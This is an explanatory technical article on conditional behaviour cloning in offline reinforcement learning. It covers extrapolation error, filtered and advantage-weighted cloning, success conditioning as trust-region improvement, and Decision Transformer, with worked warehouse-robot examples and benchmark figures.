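# Conditional behaviour cloning, from offline reinforcement learning to language model alignment

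## Offline reinforcement learning and behaviour cloning

Conditional behaviour cloning trains a model to act well using records of both good and bad behaviour. Each record has a label for how well the behaviour turned out, and the model learns to predict the behaviour from the situation and the label. At run time, the user supplies the label for a good outcome. Researchers developed the method mainly in reinforcement learning, where the best-known example is Decision Transformer, a sequence model that takes a target score as one of its inputs. They later applied it to language models, using reward scores, quality tokens or written feedback as labels. The method addresses a difficulty in older ways of learning from records.

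### States, actions, returns and advantages

Reinforcement learning is the study of how a system can learn to act from rewards. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) set out the standard terms in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, and a small example shows most of them. A robot carries parcels from a loading bay to a shelf. Its *state* is its position, its *action* is its next move, and its *reward* is a number it receives after each move. Every move earns −1, and the move that reaches the shelf earns an additional 10. One move from the bay, the robot comes to a fork, where it can reach the shelf in two more moves by the left branch or six by the right.

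A *trajectory* is one recorded run of states, actions and rewards. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards, so a run by the left branch returns 10 − 3 = 7 and a run by the right branch returns 10 − 7 = 3. The *return-to-go* counts only the rewards still to come. At the fork it is 8 on the left and 4 on the right. (Textbooks usually also shrink later rewards by a discount factor a little below one, which the example leaves out.)

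A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose the warehouse has a log of 100 runs, of which 25 went left and 75 went right. The *behaviour policy*, meaning whatever rule or mixture of rules produced the log, goes left at the fork with probability 0.25. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected return-to-go from that state under a given policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return-to-go after taking that action and then following the policy. The *advantage* is the gap between them:

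A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

At the fork, V is 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5, so going left has an advantage of +3 and going right has an advantage of −1. The advantage measures what the choice of action added, regardless of how promising the state already was.

### Why a fixed dataset is hard to learn from

Most reinforcement learning works by trial and error, in which the system acts, receives a reward and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, the system learns from a fixed dataset and cannot act until training is over. Levine and colleagues discuss medicine as one example. Letting a half-trained policy treat patients would be unacceptable, but hospitals already have treatment histories that it could learn from.

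The aim is to do better than the behaviour in the log. This requires acting differently, so the learner has to estimate the value of actions that the log may barely contain. Q-learning, the classic method, fits each Q(s, a) to the reward just received plus the *highest* Q-value available in the next state. The fork might also have an unmarked door that no recorded run ever tried. The route through it goes round the back of the building and takes nine moves, so its true value is 1. The neural network that stores the Q-values has never had a door example to fit, but it still outputs a value for the door, say 9. This is higher than the values for left (8) and right (4), so the robot's policy switches to the door. The estimate back at the loading bay also rises from 7 to 8, because training passes the error to earlier states.

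This can happen even if the network's errors are not biased upwards, because the maximum selects the errors that happen to be high. A guess of −3 for the door would have caused no problem. With live interaction, the robot would try the door once and its estimate would fall, but a fixed log gives it no way to correct the error.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error. On a simulated hopping robot, they trained two copies of the same algorithm on the same stream of experience, with only one copy choosing the actions. The other copy did much worse in every trial. The algorithm failed to learn the task even when given a million steps from a trained expert. It soon moved to actions the expert did not take, and its value estimates diverged. Levine and colleagues reproduce a related result in which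 the return first climbs and then drops sharply during training. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the drop, so ordinary overfitting is a poor explanation.

Value-based methods counter overestimation by being pessimistic about unfamiliar actions or by not evaluating them at all. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) adds a term to the training loss that lowers the Q-values of actions the learned policy favours and raises those of actions in the data. With a strong enough penalty, the estimated value of the policy becomes a lower bound on its true value. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) never evaluates unseen actions. It replaces the maximum with an upper *expectile* of the recorded actions' values, which is an average that gives more weight to values above it than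 to values below it. A setting τ controls how uneven the weighting is. At the fork, τ = 0.5 gives the plain mean of 5, τ = 0.9 gives 7, and as τ approaches 1 the result approaches 8, the best value in the log. The door never enters the calculation. Overestimation remains an active research problem, which *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also tries to fix.

The standard benchmark for such methods is *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of fixed datasets for simulated walking robots, robot hands, mazes and other tasks, with data of known origin and varied quality. Its scores run from roughly 0 for random actions to 100 for an expert.

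Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) report in *Minari* that D4RL is still the default benchmark in late 2026. They rebuilt its datasets because the originals depend on abandoned simulator software. Their reruns also suggest how fragile value-based methods can be. When a robot hand had to hammer a nail, conservative Q-learning scored 0.3 even with expert data, while plain imitation scored 131.5. They used an existing library's settings without retuning them, so the low score reflects the method's sensitivity to its settings more than the best it can do.

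### Behaviour cloning and its limit

Behaviour cloning is the plain imitation in that comparison. It treats the log as a supervised learning problem, with the state as input and the recorded action as the correct answer, and it minimises

L(π) = − Σ log π(a | s)

summed over every step of every run. The loss is low when the policy π gives high probability to the actions in the log. The formula contains no value function and no maximum, so there is nothing for a wild guess about the door to corrupt.

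The loss contains no reward either, so cloning copies the bad actions in the log as well as the good ones. Given plenty of data, the policy that minimises this loss is the behaviour policy itself. The cloned robot goes left a quarter of the time and right three quarters of the time, so its expected return from the fork is 5, the average return in the log.

In practice, a clone may not achieve even the average. If it always takes its most probable action, it goes right every time and collects 4. If the action is a steering angle and the policy can represent only a single peak, the best fit to a mixture of left and right turns may be to drive straight at the wall between the branches. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, warns about this kind of averaging. Small mistakes also accumulate. Levine and colleagues restate a known bound for the favourable case in which every recorded action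 is the best one available. If the clone errs with probability ε on states like those in the log, its expected number of mistakes over a run of H steps can grow with εH² rather than εH, because one mistake can put the robot in a state the log does not cover, where it may make up to H more.

Bista nonetheless recommends running behaviour cloning first as a baseline. If an elaborate offline method cannot beat it, the data may contain too little information for an improvement, or the method may be overfitting its value estimates.

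### Filtering the data

The simplest way to make cloning take account of reward is to delete the bad runs first. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, give the usual recipe for this filtered behaviour cloning. On locomotion and kitchen tasks they kept the top 10% of trajectories by return, and in mazes, where a run either succeeds or fails, they kept all the successes. The loss stays the same. In the warehouse, keeping the top 25 runs produces a robot that always goes left and collects 8 from the fork. The same procedure applied to text is called rejection sampling fine-tuning. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, treat filtered behaviour cloning as the simple baseline for judging return-conditioned methods.

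Filtering discards most of the data. D4RL's pen-twirling task has only 25 human demonstrations, so keeping the top 10% leaves two or three. On the rebuilt version, Younis and colleagues report scores of 56.9 for cloning everything and 17.5 for cloning the top tenth. On their own datasets for the hopping robot, the two methods perform about equally, averaging 95.4 and 95.8 respectively. The runs within each of those datasets are of roughly the same skill level, so the top tenth differs little from the rest. Filtering should help most when a dataset is large and its runs vary in quality.

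A return filter is also crude because it keeps or removes whole runs. It discards the good early actions in a run that ended badly, and it keeps the mistakes in a run that succeeded by luck. Filtering also removes all examples of states that occur only in poor runs. The filtered warehouse log, for example, has no robot halfway along the right branch, so a robot that ends up there has nothing to imitate.

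### Weighting the data

Weighted regression keeps every example and changes how much each one counts. In the older version, reward-weighted regression, each term of the cloning loss carries a weight exp(R/β), where R is the return that followed the action and β is a positive constant called the temperature. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, put the advantage in place of the return:

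L(π) = − Σ exp(A(s, a)/β) · log π(a | s)

The procedure has two steps, both of which are supervised learning. The first fits V(s) to the recorded returns-to-go by ordinary regression. The second subtracts V(s) from the return-to-go that followed each action to estimate the advantage, then clones the actions with the resulting weights.

Subtracting V rescales the weights of all actions in a state by the same factor, so it changes the balance between states but not between actions within a state. With raw returns, a mediocre move made next to the shelf can outweigh an excellent move made from a hopeless position, and a network of limited capacity will then fit the high-return states at the expense of the rest. Peng and colleagues report that subtracting V greatly improved results in their experiments.

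The exponential comes out of a constrained optimisation. Peng and colleagues look for the policy with the highest expected advantage, subject to a cap on how far it may drift from the data. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of the difference between two probability distributions. With μ for the behaviour policy, the solution is

π*(a | s) = μ(a | s) · exp(A(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

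where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one and β acts as the price of leaving the data. Fitting a network to π* gives the weighted loss above. Because μ appears as a factor, an action with zero probability in the data keeps zero probability in the solution, and the robot never tries the door.

The temperature decides how strongly the good runs dominate. For the warehouse log the formula gives:

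| β | Weight of a left run relative to a right run | Probability of going left | Expected return from the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 1 | 25% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 48% | 5.9 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 71% | 6.8 |
| 1 | 55 | 95% | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 2,981 | 99.9% | 8.0 |

When advantage estimates are noisy, a low temperature can give a few examples enormous weights and destabilise training, so Peng and colleagues cap the weights. This example doesn't show the problem because it has two actions and exact advantages.

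The method has held up well. Implicit Q-learning uses the same kind of weight to turn its value estimates into a policy. In the tests by Younis and colleagues, AWAC, a relative of advantage-weighted regression that learns a Q-function as well, averaged 72.8 on mazes with a four-legged robot, against 47.0 for plain cloning and 44.0 for the filtered kind. But it fell to 29.4 on expert data for a two-legged walker, where plain cloning scored 101.9, so some of the fragility of value-based learning seems to return with the Q-function. (All these figures take the best checkpoint of each training run, which flatters methods that diverge late.)

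Both filtering and weighting also rely on the assumption that good outcomes came from good actions. Bista gives an invented log of 100,000 network-control decisions, 97% of them cautious with an average reward of 16 and 3% bold with an average reward of 21. Favouring the bold actions is right if they are better, but a mistake if their rewards were higher only because of how the old controller chose its actions. It might, for instance, have made bold moves only when traffic was light.

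Weighting formally keeps all the data, since every weight is positive. At β = 4, the slow runs still supply about half of the robot's behaviour at the fork, so it goes on imitating them. At β = 0.5, a fast run counts nearly three thousand times as much as a slow one, so the slow runs have almost no effect. No temperature lets the model learn from the slow runs without also copying them in proportion to their weight.

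Yet the slow runs contain useful information. Emmons and colleagues observe that experience that is poor for one task may be optimal for another. A trip down the right branch is a bad example of a quick delivery but a perfect example of a delivery that returns 3. It also shows how the robot moves, turns and sets down a parcel, regardless of the branch it took. Filtering discards this information, and sharp weighting nearly does. The model needs a way to learn from bad examples without imitating them.

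## How conditioning on an outcome changes an imitated policy

Labels let a model learn from slow deliveries without imitating them. At the warehouse fork, the model learns what robots did on fast deliveries separately from what they did on slow ones.

### Label, train, ask

The first step is to label each recorded action with what followed it. At the fork, every left turn gets the label 8, its return-to-go, and every right turn gets 4. The label can also be a success flag or a place the robot reached. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that uses places as labels. Any state the robot visits later in a run counts as a goal it achieved, so one recorded move can supply several training examples. If the robot misses the shelf and ends up in the charging bay, the run is still a good example of how to reach the charging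 bay.

The second step is ordinary supervised learning, with the label as an extra input:

L(π) = − Σ log π(a | s, g)

where g is the label. Brandfonbrener and colleagues study this loss with returns as labels. As in plain cloning, the correct answer for each example is the recorded action.

The third step comes at run time, when there is no outcome yet to label. The user sets the label to 8 at the fork, and the robot draws its action from the network's output for that label. The network outputs the actions that usually came before an 8 in the log. It does not plan, and it cannot check whether those actions will produce an 8 again.

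### The reweighting formula

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when π(a | s, g) equals the share of action a among the recorded cases with state s and label g. Bayes' rule splits that share into parts:

P(a | s, g) = P(a, g | s) / P(g | s) = P(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

In the log, P(a | s) is the behaviour policy. The previous section wrote it as μ, but work on conditioning usually writes it as β, which from here on has nothing to do with the temperature of weighted regression. The result is

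π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

The trained model's probability for each action is therefore the behaviour policy's probability multiplied by a factor. This factor is the chance of the outcome after that action divided by the overall chance of the outcome from that state. Actions that make the outcome more likely than usual gain probability, and actions that make it less likely lose probability. At the fork, asking for 8 gives the left branch a probability of 0.25 × 1 / 0.25 = 1. Asking for 4 gives the right branch a probability of 0.75 × 1 / 0.75 = 1. The unmarked door has β = 0, so its probability stays at zero whatever the user asks for.

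The formula also implies that conditioning on g produces exactly the policy that plain cloning would learn from the cases labelled g alone. With unlimited data, conditioning on success therefore does no better than deleting the failures. Any advantage over filtering has to come from using a shared network when data is limited, because what the network learns from slow runs can improve its imitation of fast ones. Discussing their error bounds, Brandfonbrener and colleagues likewise note that low-return runs can inform the model's behaviour at high returns if the class of policies is small and well structured. The formula doesn't give the size of this benefit, so it has to be measured in experiments.

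### A worked example

The warehouse fork is too simple to show what happens when outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose instead that a state offers three actions, each of which either succeeds or fails. The behaviour policy takes action A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1. A succeeds 20% of the time, B 50% and C 90%.

In 1,000 recorded attempts, action A succeeded in 120 of 600 tries, B in 150 of 300, and C in 90 of 100. The overall success rate is 0.36, or 360 successes. A policy conditioned on success chooses A, B and C in the same proportions as they appear among those successes, 120 to 150 to 90. A policy conditioned on failure uses their proportions among the 640 failures, 480 to 150 to 10.

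| Policy | A | B | C | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.36 |
| Conditioned on success | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Conditioned on failure | 0.750 | 0.234 | 0.016 | 0.28 |

A single network that takes a one-bit label as input represents both conditioned policies, and the user selects one by setting the bit. Mixing the two policies in proportions of 36% and 64% recovers the behaviour policy exactly, so if the model performs better than the behaviour policy under one label, it must perform worse under the other.

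The best policy always takes C and succeeds 90% of the time. Conditioning on success closes about a quarter of the gap between the imitated policy's success rate and that 90%. The conditioned policy still takes A, the worst choice, a third of the time, because A is so common in the log that it accounts for a third of all successes.

The failures can help to close more of the gap. In *Learning from Failures*, Sarangi and Sinha (2026) clone the successes and add a contrastive term. This term penalises the model unless it gives actions from successful attempts more probability than actions from failed ones, by a set margin. For one-step decisions, they prove that the combination beats success conditioning if the margin and the weight on cloning are both large enough and the actions that sometimes succeed differ in how often they do. In a test where a language model generated search identifiers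 for passages of text, the average reward was 0.53 for an early version of the model, 0.65 after cloning successes and 0.68 with the contrastive term added. The result does not extend to all tasks with several steps, since they construct one where success conditioning does better at every setting.

### Russo's theorem

Conditioning on success clearly helps in the example, but the method doesn't explicitly maximise anything. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that it nevertheless solves a *trust-region* optimisation problem. Trust-region methods look for the policy with the largest improvement, as estimated from the old policy's data, but limit how far the new policy may move from the old one, because the estimates become unreliable once the policy starts visiting different states. The best-known examples are trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and its widely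 used approximation, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In both, the user sets the limit.

If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, then V(s) and Q(s, a) are simply probabilities of success under the behaviour policy. The success-conditioned policy, π₊, becomes

π₊(a | s) = β(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)

Russo shows that three quantities are equal at every state:

- *Relative improvement* is the average advantage of the actions that π₊ chooses, divided by V. In the example it is (0.50 − 0.36) / 0.36 = 0.389.
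- *Policy change* is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence of π₊ from β. For each action, take the change in probability, square it and divide by the old probability, then add up the results. The three actions contribute 0.119, 0.045 and 0.225, which again makes 0.389.
- *Action-influence* is the variance of Q across the actions that β takes, divided by V². It measures how much the random choice of action affects the chance of success. Here it is 0.0504 / 0.1296 = 0.389.

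The proof takes a few lines. Since Q = V + A, where A is the advantage, dividing π₊ by β gives

π₊(a | s) / β(a | s) = 1 + A(s, a) / V(s)

so each action's probability changes by the fraction A/V. The χ² divergence is the average of the square of this fraction under β. The average advantage under β is zero, so the average of (A/V)² is also the variance of Q divided by V², which is the action-influence. The relative improvement is the average of A/V under π₊, or equivalently the average of (1 + A/V) · (A/V) under β. The first term averages to zero and leaves (A/V)² once more.

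The trust-region result needs one more ingredient, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Take any candidate policy π and write x for π/β − 1, the fractional change it makes to each action's probability, and y for A/V. The relative improvement of π is the average of xy under β, and the inequality limits it:

average of xy ≤ √(average of x²) · √(average of y²)

The average of x² is the policy's χ² divergence from β, and the average of y² is the action-influence. If the divergence is capped at the action-influence, no policy can improve by more than the action-influence. The success-conditioned policy has x = y, so it improves by exactly that amount. For tasks with many states, Russo sums the divergences and the influences over states, weighting each state by how often successful runs visit it.

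In a task with several steps, the identity measures the gain from changing one decision and then following the old policy. Changing every decision gains at least as much, because the later steps improve too. Exact success conditioning therefore cannot lower the chance of success from any state.

The theorem is less flattering to the method than it first appears. Nobody chose the cap for a reason; it is simply the distance that conditioning happens to move. By the same inequality, a policy that moved twice as far in the same direction would gain twice as much, as long as no probability fell below zero. In the example, its probabilities would be 0.067, 0.533 and 0.4, and its success rate 0.64. So conditioning moves in the most efficient direction, but the theorem gives no reason to stop where it stops. (Guidance, which a later section covers, exaggerates the condition at run time to go further.)

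The identity lets a user check for improvement without running the new policy and judging the results. The χ² change requires only the two policies' probabilities at states from successful runs that the user already has. If fine-tuning on successes has barely changed the model, the improvement is also small. Russo leaves open how well this check works in large-scale training. A trained network only approximates π₊, and Russo bounds the resulting error in its success rate by √(MΔ/2), where Δ is the excess training loss and M measures the mismatch between the states in the successful recorded runs and those the new policy visits. For text, M is 1, as the section on fine-tuning explains.

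Graded returns must be converted to successes and failures before this analysis applies. Russo rescales the return to lie between 0 and 1 and then labels each run a success with that probability, so the chance of success equals the expected rescaled return. The choice of scale affects how much conditioning changes the policy. Dividing the warehouse returns-to-go by 10 gives success rates of 0.8 for left and 0.4 for right, and conditioning on success raises the probability of going left from 25% to 40%. Rescaling so that 4 becomes 0 and 8 becomes 1 raises it to 100%. Both scales rank all policies in the same order, but they give different values of V. Because action-influence has V² in the denominator, the policy changes less when even the lowest rescaled return is high. In practice, people more often count a run as a success when its return passes a threshold, which can favour lucky actions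 over good ones, as the section on failures explains.

### Near-ties and rare actions

Russo's example is a two-armed bandit, a one-step task with two actions. One arm succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505, and the behaviour policy pulls each half the time. After conditioning on success, the policy pulls them with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505 respectively. This raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, whereas always pulling the better arm would give 0.505. Conditioning therefore closes only 1% of the gap, even with unlimited data. The small gain follows from the identity, since the action-influence is 0.0001.

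That case matters little because the arms are nearly equal. Rare good actions are a more serious problem. Conditioning multiplies an action's probability by Q/V, which is at most 1/V because Q cannot exceed 1. For example, if the common actions all succeed 36% of the time and one action, which β takes once in a thousand attempts, always succeeds, conditioning raises that action's probability from 0.001 to only 0.0028. The overall success rate rises from 0.3606 to 0.3618, whereas a policy that always took the rare action would succeed every time.

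The χ² divergence has the same bias because it divides each squared change in probability by the old probability. Russo shows that under a fixed χ² cap, the most probability a policy can give to an action that β takes with small probability δ is proportional to √δ. Under a cap on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the kind behind advantage-weighted regression, it is proportional to 1/log(1/δ). For an action that β takes once in 10,000 attempts, these expressions are about 0.01 and 0.11, each still multiplied by a constant that depends on the cap. TRPO measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the opposite direction and so penalises dropping actions that the old policy took, which the χ² cap restricts only weakly.

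Conditioning on success can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/V, which limits the damage if an action that succeeded in all three of its tries was just lucky. Weighted regression at a low temperature has no such limit unless the user caps the weights. However, the limit also means that a single round of conditioning can leave a good action rare if it was rare in the data.

### More rounds, fresher data

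A natural remedy is to run the conditioned policy, record new attempts, label them and condition again. Each round multiplies the current policy by its own Q/V. In the three-action example, repetition works well:

| Rounds | A | B | C | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.133 | 0.417 | 0.450 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.326 | 0.633 | 0.74 |
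| 5 | 0.003 | 0.137 | 0.861 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.992 | 0.90 |

The two-armed bandit takes 230 rounds to give the better arm a probability of 0.99.

Russo listed the convergence of this process as an open question, but Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) had already answered part of it in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*. They studied reward-weighted regression with the return itself as the weight, instead of its exponential, and derived the same update, β · Q/V. They proved that repeating this update leads to the best possible policy if the first policy gives every action some probability. They trace the approach back to work by Dayan and Hinton in 1997. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, allow the first policy to give some actions zero probability. Those actions stay at zero, and success conditioning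 converges to the best policy among those that use only actions the first policy could take.

Brun and Sun also bound the number of rounds. In one-step tasks, getting within ε of the best success rate takes a number of rounds proportional to log(1/ε), with a constant that grows without limit as the second-best action approaches the best. In longer tasks with discounted rewards, their bound is proportional to 1/εᵖ, where p depends on the task and can be arbitrarily large. Value iteration, a standard method for tasks whose rules are known, needs only about log(1/ε) rounds in these longer tasks. Brun and Sun's bounds are for the worst case, so typical tasks may need fewer rounds, but the bounds also assume exact values of Q, which nobody has in practice.

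Taken to its limit, the remedy turns into a much older algorithm. REINFORCE is the basic *policy gradient* method. It runs the current policy, adjusts the network's parameters a little in the direction that increases expected reward, and then runs the new policy to get fresh data. Now consider success conditioning by gradient descent. Collect runs from the current policy, keep the successes, and take N small steps that make the recorded actions more probable. Write ρ for the policy's overall success rate. Keeping only the successes is the same as multiplying each run's contribution by its reward, 1 or 0, and dividing by ρ. The average direction of the first step is therefore

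(1/ρ) · (gradient of ρ)

which is the REINFORCE direction times a positive number. If N = 1, with fresh data after every step, the two algorithms differ only in step size. If N is larger, the later steps continue towards π₊ for the policy that produced the data, and they no longer follow the gradient for the current policy. Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020), in *An operator view of policy gradient methods*, had already described REINFORCE as a single step towards a return-weighted version of the current policy. Their analysis also explains why such methods stall when a policy becomes nearly deterministic: the gain depends on the variance of the returns, and a policy that always does the same thing has little variance to learn from.

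Russo argues that the distinction matters because generating and judging new runs often takes far more resources than taking extra training steps on old ones. Old data are stale for a policy gradient and need correcting, but success conditioning can use them as they are because they define its target.

A small controlled experiment gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost by using supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained a four-billion-parameter language model on artificial counting problems. One version used supervised learning on correct answers sampled once from the original model. Another used GRPO, a policy gradient method that samples several answers to each problem and scores each answer relative to the others. On the main set of training problems, GRPO reached 77.8% accuracy and the supervised version 66.9%, which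 was no better than the original model's 67.3%. Three rounds of supervised learning, with new samples from the latest model each time, reached 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap between the first supervised version and GRPO.

Fresh data therefore seem to help, but the experiment can't show how much of the remaining gap they explain, because GRPO both refreshed its data 300 times and learned from wrong answers, which the supervised version discarded. The accuracy figures come from greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most probable next token, while Russo's identity concerns the success rate when the policy samples its actions. Sampled accuracy rose from 42.5% to between 51% and 54% after a single round of supervised learning. However, Chaudhry found that rewarding the model just for stating a final answer raised sampled accuracy to 60.3%, so much of the gain from supervised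 learning may come from formatting.

### Several goals in one log

The conditioned policy is guaranteed to do no worse than the behaviour policy, but this can be the wrong comparison when the log mixes behaviour aimed at different goals.

Suppose that half of a robot's orders are for shelf A and half are for shelf B. Route 1 leads to A 60% of the time and to B 40% of the time, and route 2 does the reverse. The robot takes route 1 with probability 0.9 when the order is for A, and route 2 with probability 0.9 when the order is for B, so it reaches the correct shelf 58% of the time. Relabelling replaces each order with the shelf the robot reached, and each route accounts for half the runs in the pooled log. Conditioning on arrival at A therefore gives route 1 a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.6, and the new policy reaches A 52% of the time. This is better than the pooled policy's 50% but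 worse than the original policy's 58%. Collecting new data with the relabelled policy doesn't help, because each route still accounts for half the runs when the data is pooled.

Eysenbach and colleagues describe this as an averaging step followed by an improvement step, and they prove that the averaging can lower performance more than the improvement raises it. They find that averaging does no harm when different goals lead through different states, and that it can help when the goals require similar actions. It can do harm when different goals require different actions in the same states. If only one goal matters, the user can avoid the problem by requesting that goal in every new run.

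When there are several goals, the proposed fix is to train a second network that clones the pooled behaviour without labels. Dividing the conditioned policy by this clone leaves a factor proportional to Q, which measures how much each action helps with the goal. Multiplying the original goal-following policy by that factor undoes the averaging. In the two-route example, for orders for A, this raises the probability of route 1 from 0.9 to 0.93 and the success rate from 58% to 58.6%.

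On a standard set of simulated goal-reaching tasks, the repair's median improvement was only 3%. It was 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the actions in the data, and 62% when they made some goals much more common than others. They suspect the standard tasks happen to be easy for plain conditioning because their data are close to uniform, which real logs often are not.

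## Decision Transformer and other return-conditioned policies

Conditioning on goals grew out of the relabelling trick from the previous section, which treats the state where a failed run ended as its goal. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) store every run twice, once with its original goal and once with its final state as the goal. The second copy is valid because the goal affects which actions the system takes but not how the world responds to them. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) traces relabelling to a 1993 paper by Leslie Kaelbling and calls hindsight experience replay its most common form.

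A toy task shows how much relabelling can matter. The state is a row of bits, each action flips one bit, and every step earns −1 until the row matches a target pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so a system that starts by acting at random will almost never see a reward other than −1. A standard Q-learning network solved the task with up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it.

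*Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019) presents goal-conditioned supervised learning, which, unlike hindsight experience replay, doesn't train a Q-function. The algorithm trains a policy by cloning its own relabelled runs, uses the new policy to collect more runs, and repeats. It needs no hand-written reward or demonstrations, but it discovers new behaviour mainly through the randomness of its policy.

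Emmons and colleagues later tested whether the repeated data collection was necessary. They trained a policy once on runs of random actions in the same five tasks, and it reached the goal 62% of the time on average, against 58% for the iterated method. They conclude that offline training is enough here, but the higher average comes from a single task, opening a door, where their policy succeeded 96% of the time against 28%. The iterated method did better on the other four.

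### Asking for a return

Many tasks have a score but no specific goal state. Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, which Jürgen Schmidhuber outlined in a 2019 report, replaces the goal with a command such as "earn a return of 8 in the next two steps". It is called upside-down because it takes the return as an input and outputs an action, the reverse of a Q-function. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned the proposal into a working algorithm.

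For a small log, a table of counts is enough. The probability of action a is

N(s, R, H, a) / N(s, R, H)

where the denominator counts the recorded stretches that started in state s, lasted H steps and earned R, and the numerator counts those that also began with a. This is the conditioned policy of the previous section with the pair (R, H) as its label. At the warehouse fork, "8 in two moves" gives the left branch and "4 in six moves" gives the right. A neural network takes the place of the table in larger tasks, where most commands have no exact match in the log.

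The algorithm collects its own data in rounds. In each round, it trains on the best runs so far, then collects new ones. To aim slightly higher, it picks the desired return for new runs at random between the mean return of the top runs and one standard deviation above that mean. During a run, it subtracts each reward from the desired return and counts down the remaining steps.

Srivastava and colleagues compared upside-down reinforcement learning with established algorithms on four simulated tasks. It beat both of the algorithms tested on a video game and matched the best of three on a swimming robot. It learned to land a lunar module but ended behind one of the other algorithms, and it was much slower to learn to balance a double pendulum. When all reward was withheld until the end of each run, it kept much of its performance, while most of the other algorithms became unstable or failed.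 The returns it obtained also closely matched the desired ones, with a correlation of about 0.98 in one trained lunar lander. *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) showed that a command can also specify a relation to a given number instead of an exact return, though only in very simple tasks.

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, arrived at almost the same method from the constrained optimisation behind advantage-weighted regression. Applied to whole runs, its solution is the recorded distribution multiplied by exp(R/T), where R is a run's return and T is the temperature. They split this solution into two parts:

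p\*(run | R) = p(run | R)

p\*(R) ∝ p(R) · exp(R/T)

Runs with a given return need no reweighting, so ordinary conditional cloning can learn them. The exponential weight is instead applied when choosing the target return, so that high returns are requested more often than they occur in the data.

In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, advantages worked much better than returns as labels. On fixed datasets from a half-trained policy, the return-conditioned version only matched plain cloning, while the advantage-conditioned version beat the average of the data. Adding exponential weights to the training loss substantially improved both versions in online training. Kumar and colleagues describe the weights as optional, and even without them, their advantage-conditioned policies did at least about as well as PPO. Later papers, including one by Emmons and colleagues, still took the improvement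 as a sign that conditioning needs advantage weighting to do well.

Both teams also had trouble getting a network to use its label. Concatenating the label with the state gave worse results or, for Srivastava and colleagues, very inconsistent ones. Both teams instead used layers that multiply the network's activations by a function of the label, which makes the label hard to ignore.

### How Decision Transformer works

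Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, used a transformer instead, the architecture behind language models. A transformer predicts items in a sequence from the items before them, so they wrote each run as a sequence:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here Rₜ is the return-to-go at step t, sₜ the state and aₜ the action. The sequence contains returns-to-go rather than rewards because the user wants to specify what should happen next, and a reward describes what has already happened. Each of the three kinds of item has its own learned layer, which turns the item into a vector, or token. The model then adds to each token a learned vector for its time step. The input covers the last K steps, so it has 3K tokens.

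At the position of each state token, the model predicts the action that followed. It can use earlier tokens and the current return-to-go but nothing later. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the loss is the squared error

L = average over t of (aₜ − predicted aₜ)²

and for discrete actions it is −log π(aₜ | history, Rₜ, sₜ), the usual cloning loss. With the squared error, the averaging problem of plain cloning remains wherever different actions share a label and a history. Chen and colleagues also tried training the model to predict states and returns, but it did not improve performance.

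At run time, a short loop supplies the labels. In the warehouse it works like this:

1. The user sets the target at the loading bay to 7. The model outputs the move to the fork, which earns −1.
2. The program subtracts the reward, and 7 − (−1) = 8 becomes the new target. At the fork, 8 was always the label of a left turn, so the robot goes left and earns −1 again.
3. The target is now 9. The last move earns −1 + 10 = 9, and the target ends at 0.

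The subtraction reproduces the labels from training as long as the run goes to plan. If the robot slips into the right branch, its target also rises to 9, but every recorded robot at that spot had a label of 5. The model then receives a combination of state and label that was absent from the training data. Srivastava and colleagues had a similar problem in lunar landing, where negative rewards could push the desired return above what was achievable, so they capped it.

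Decision Transformer performed much better in video games when it was given earlier steps as well as the current one. With only the current step, its score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong. Chen and colleagues suggest that the earlier steps let the model identify which of the many policies in the data it is imitating.

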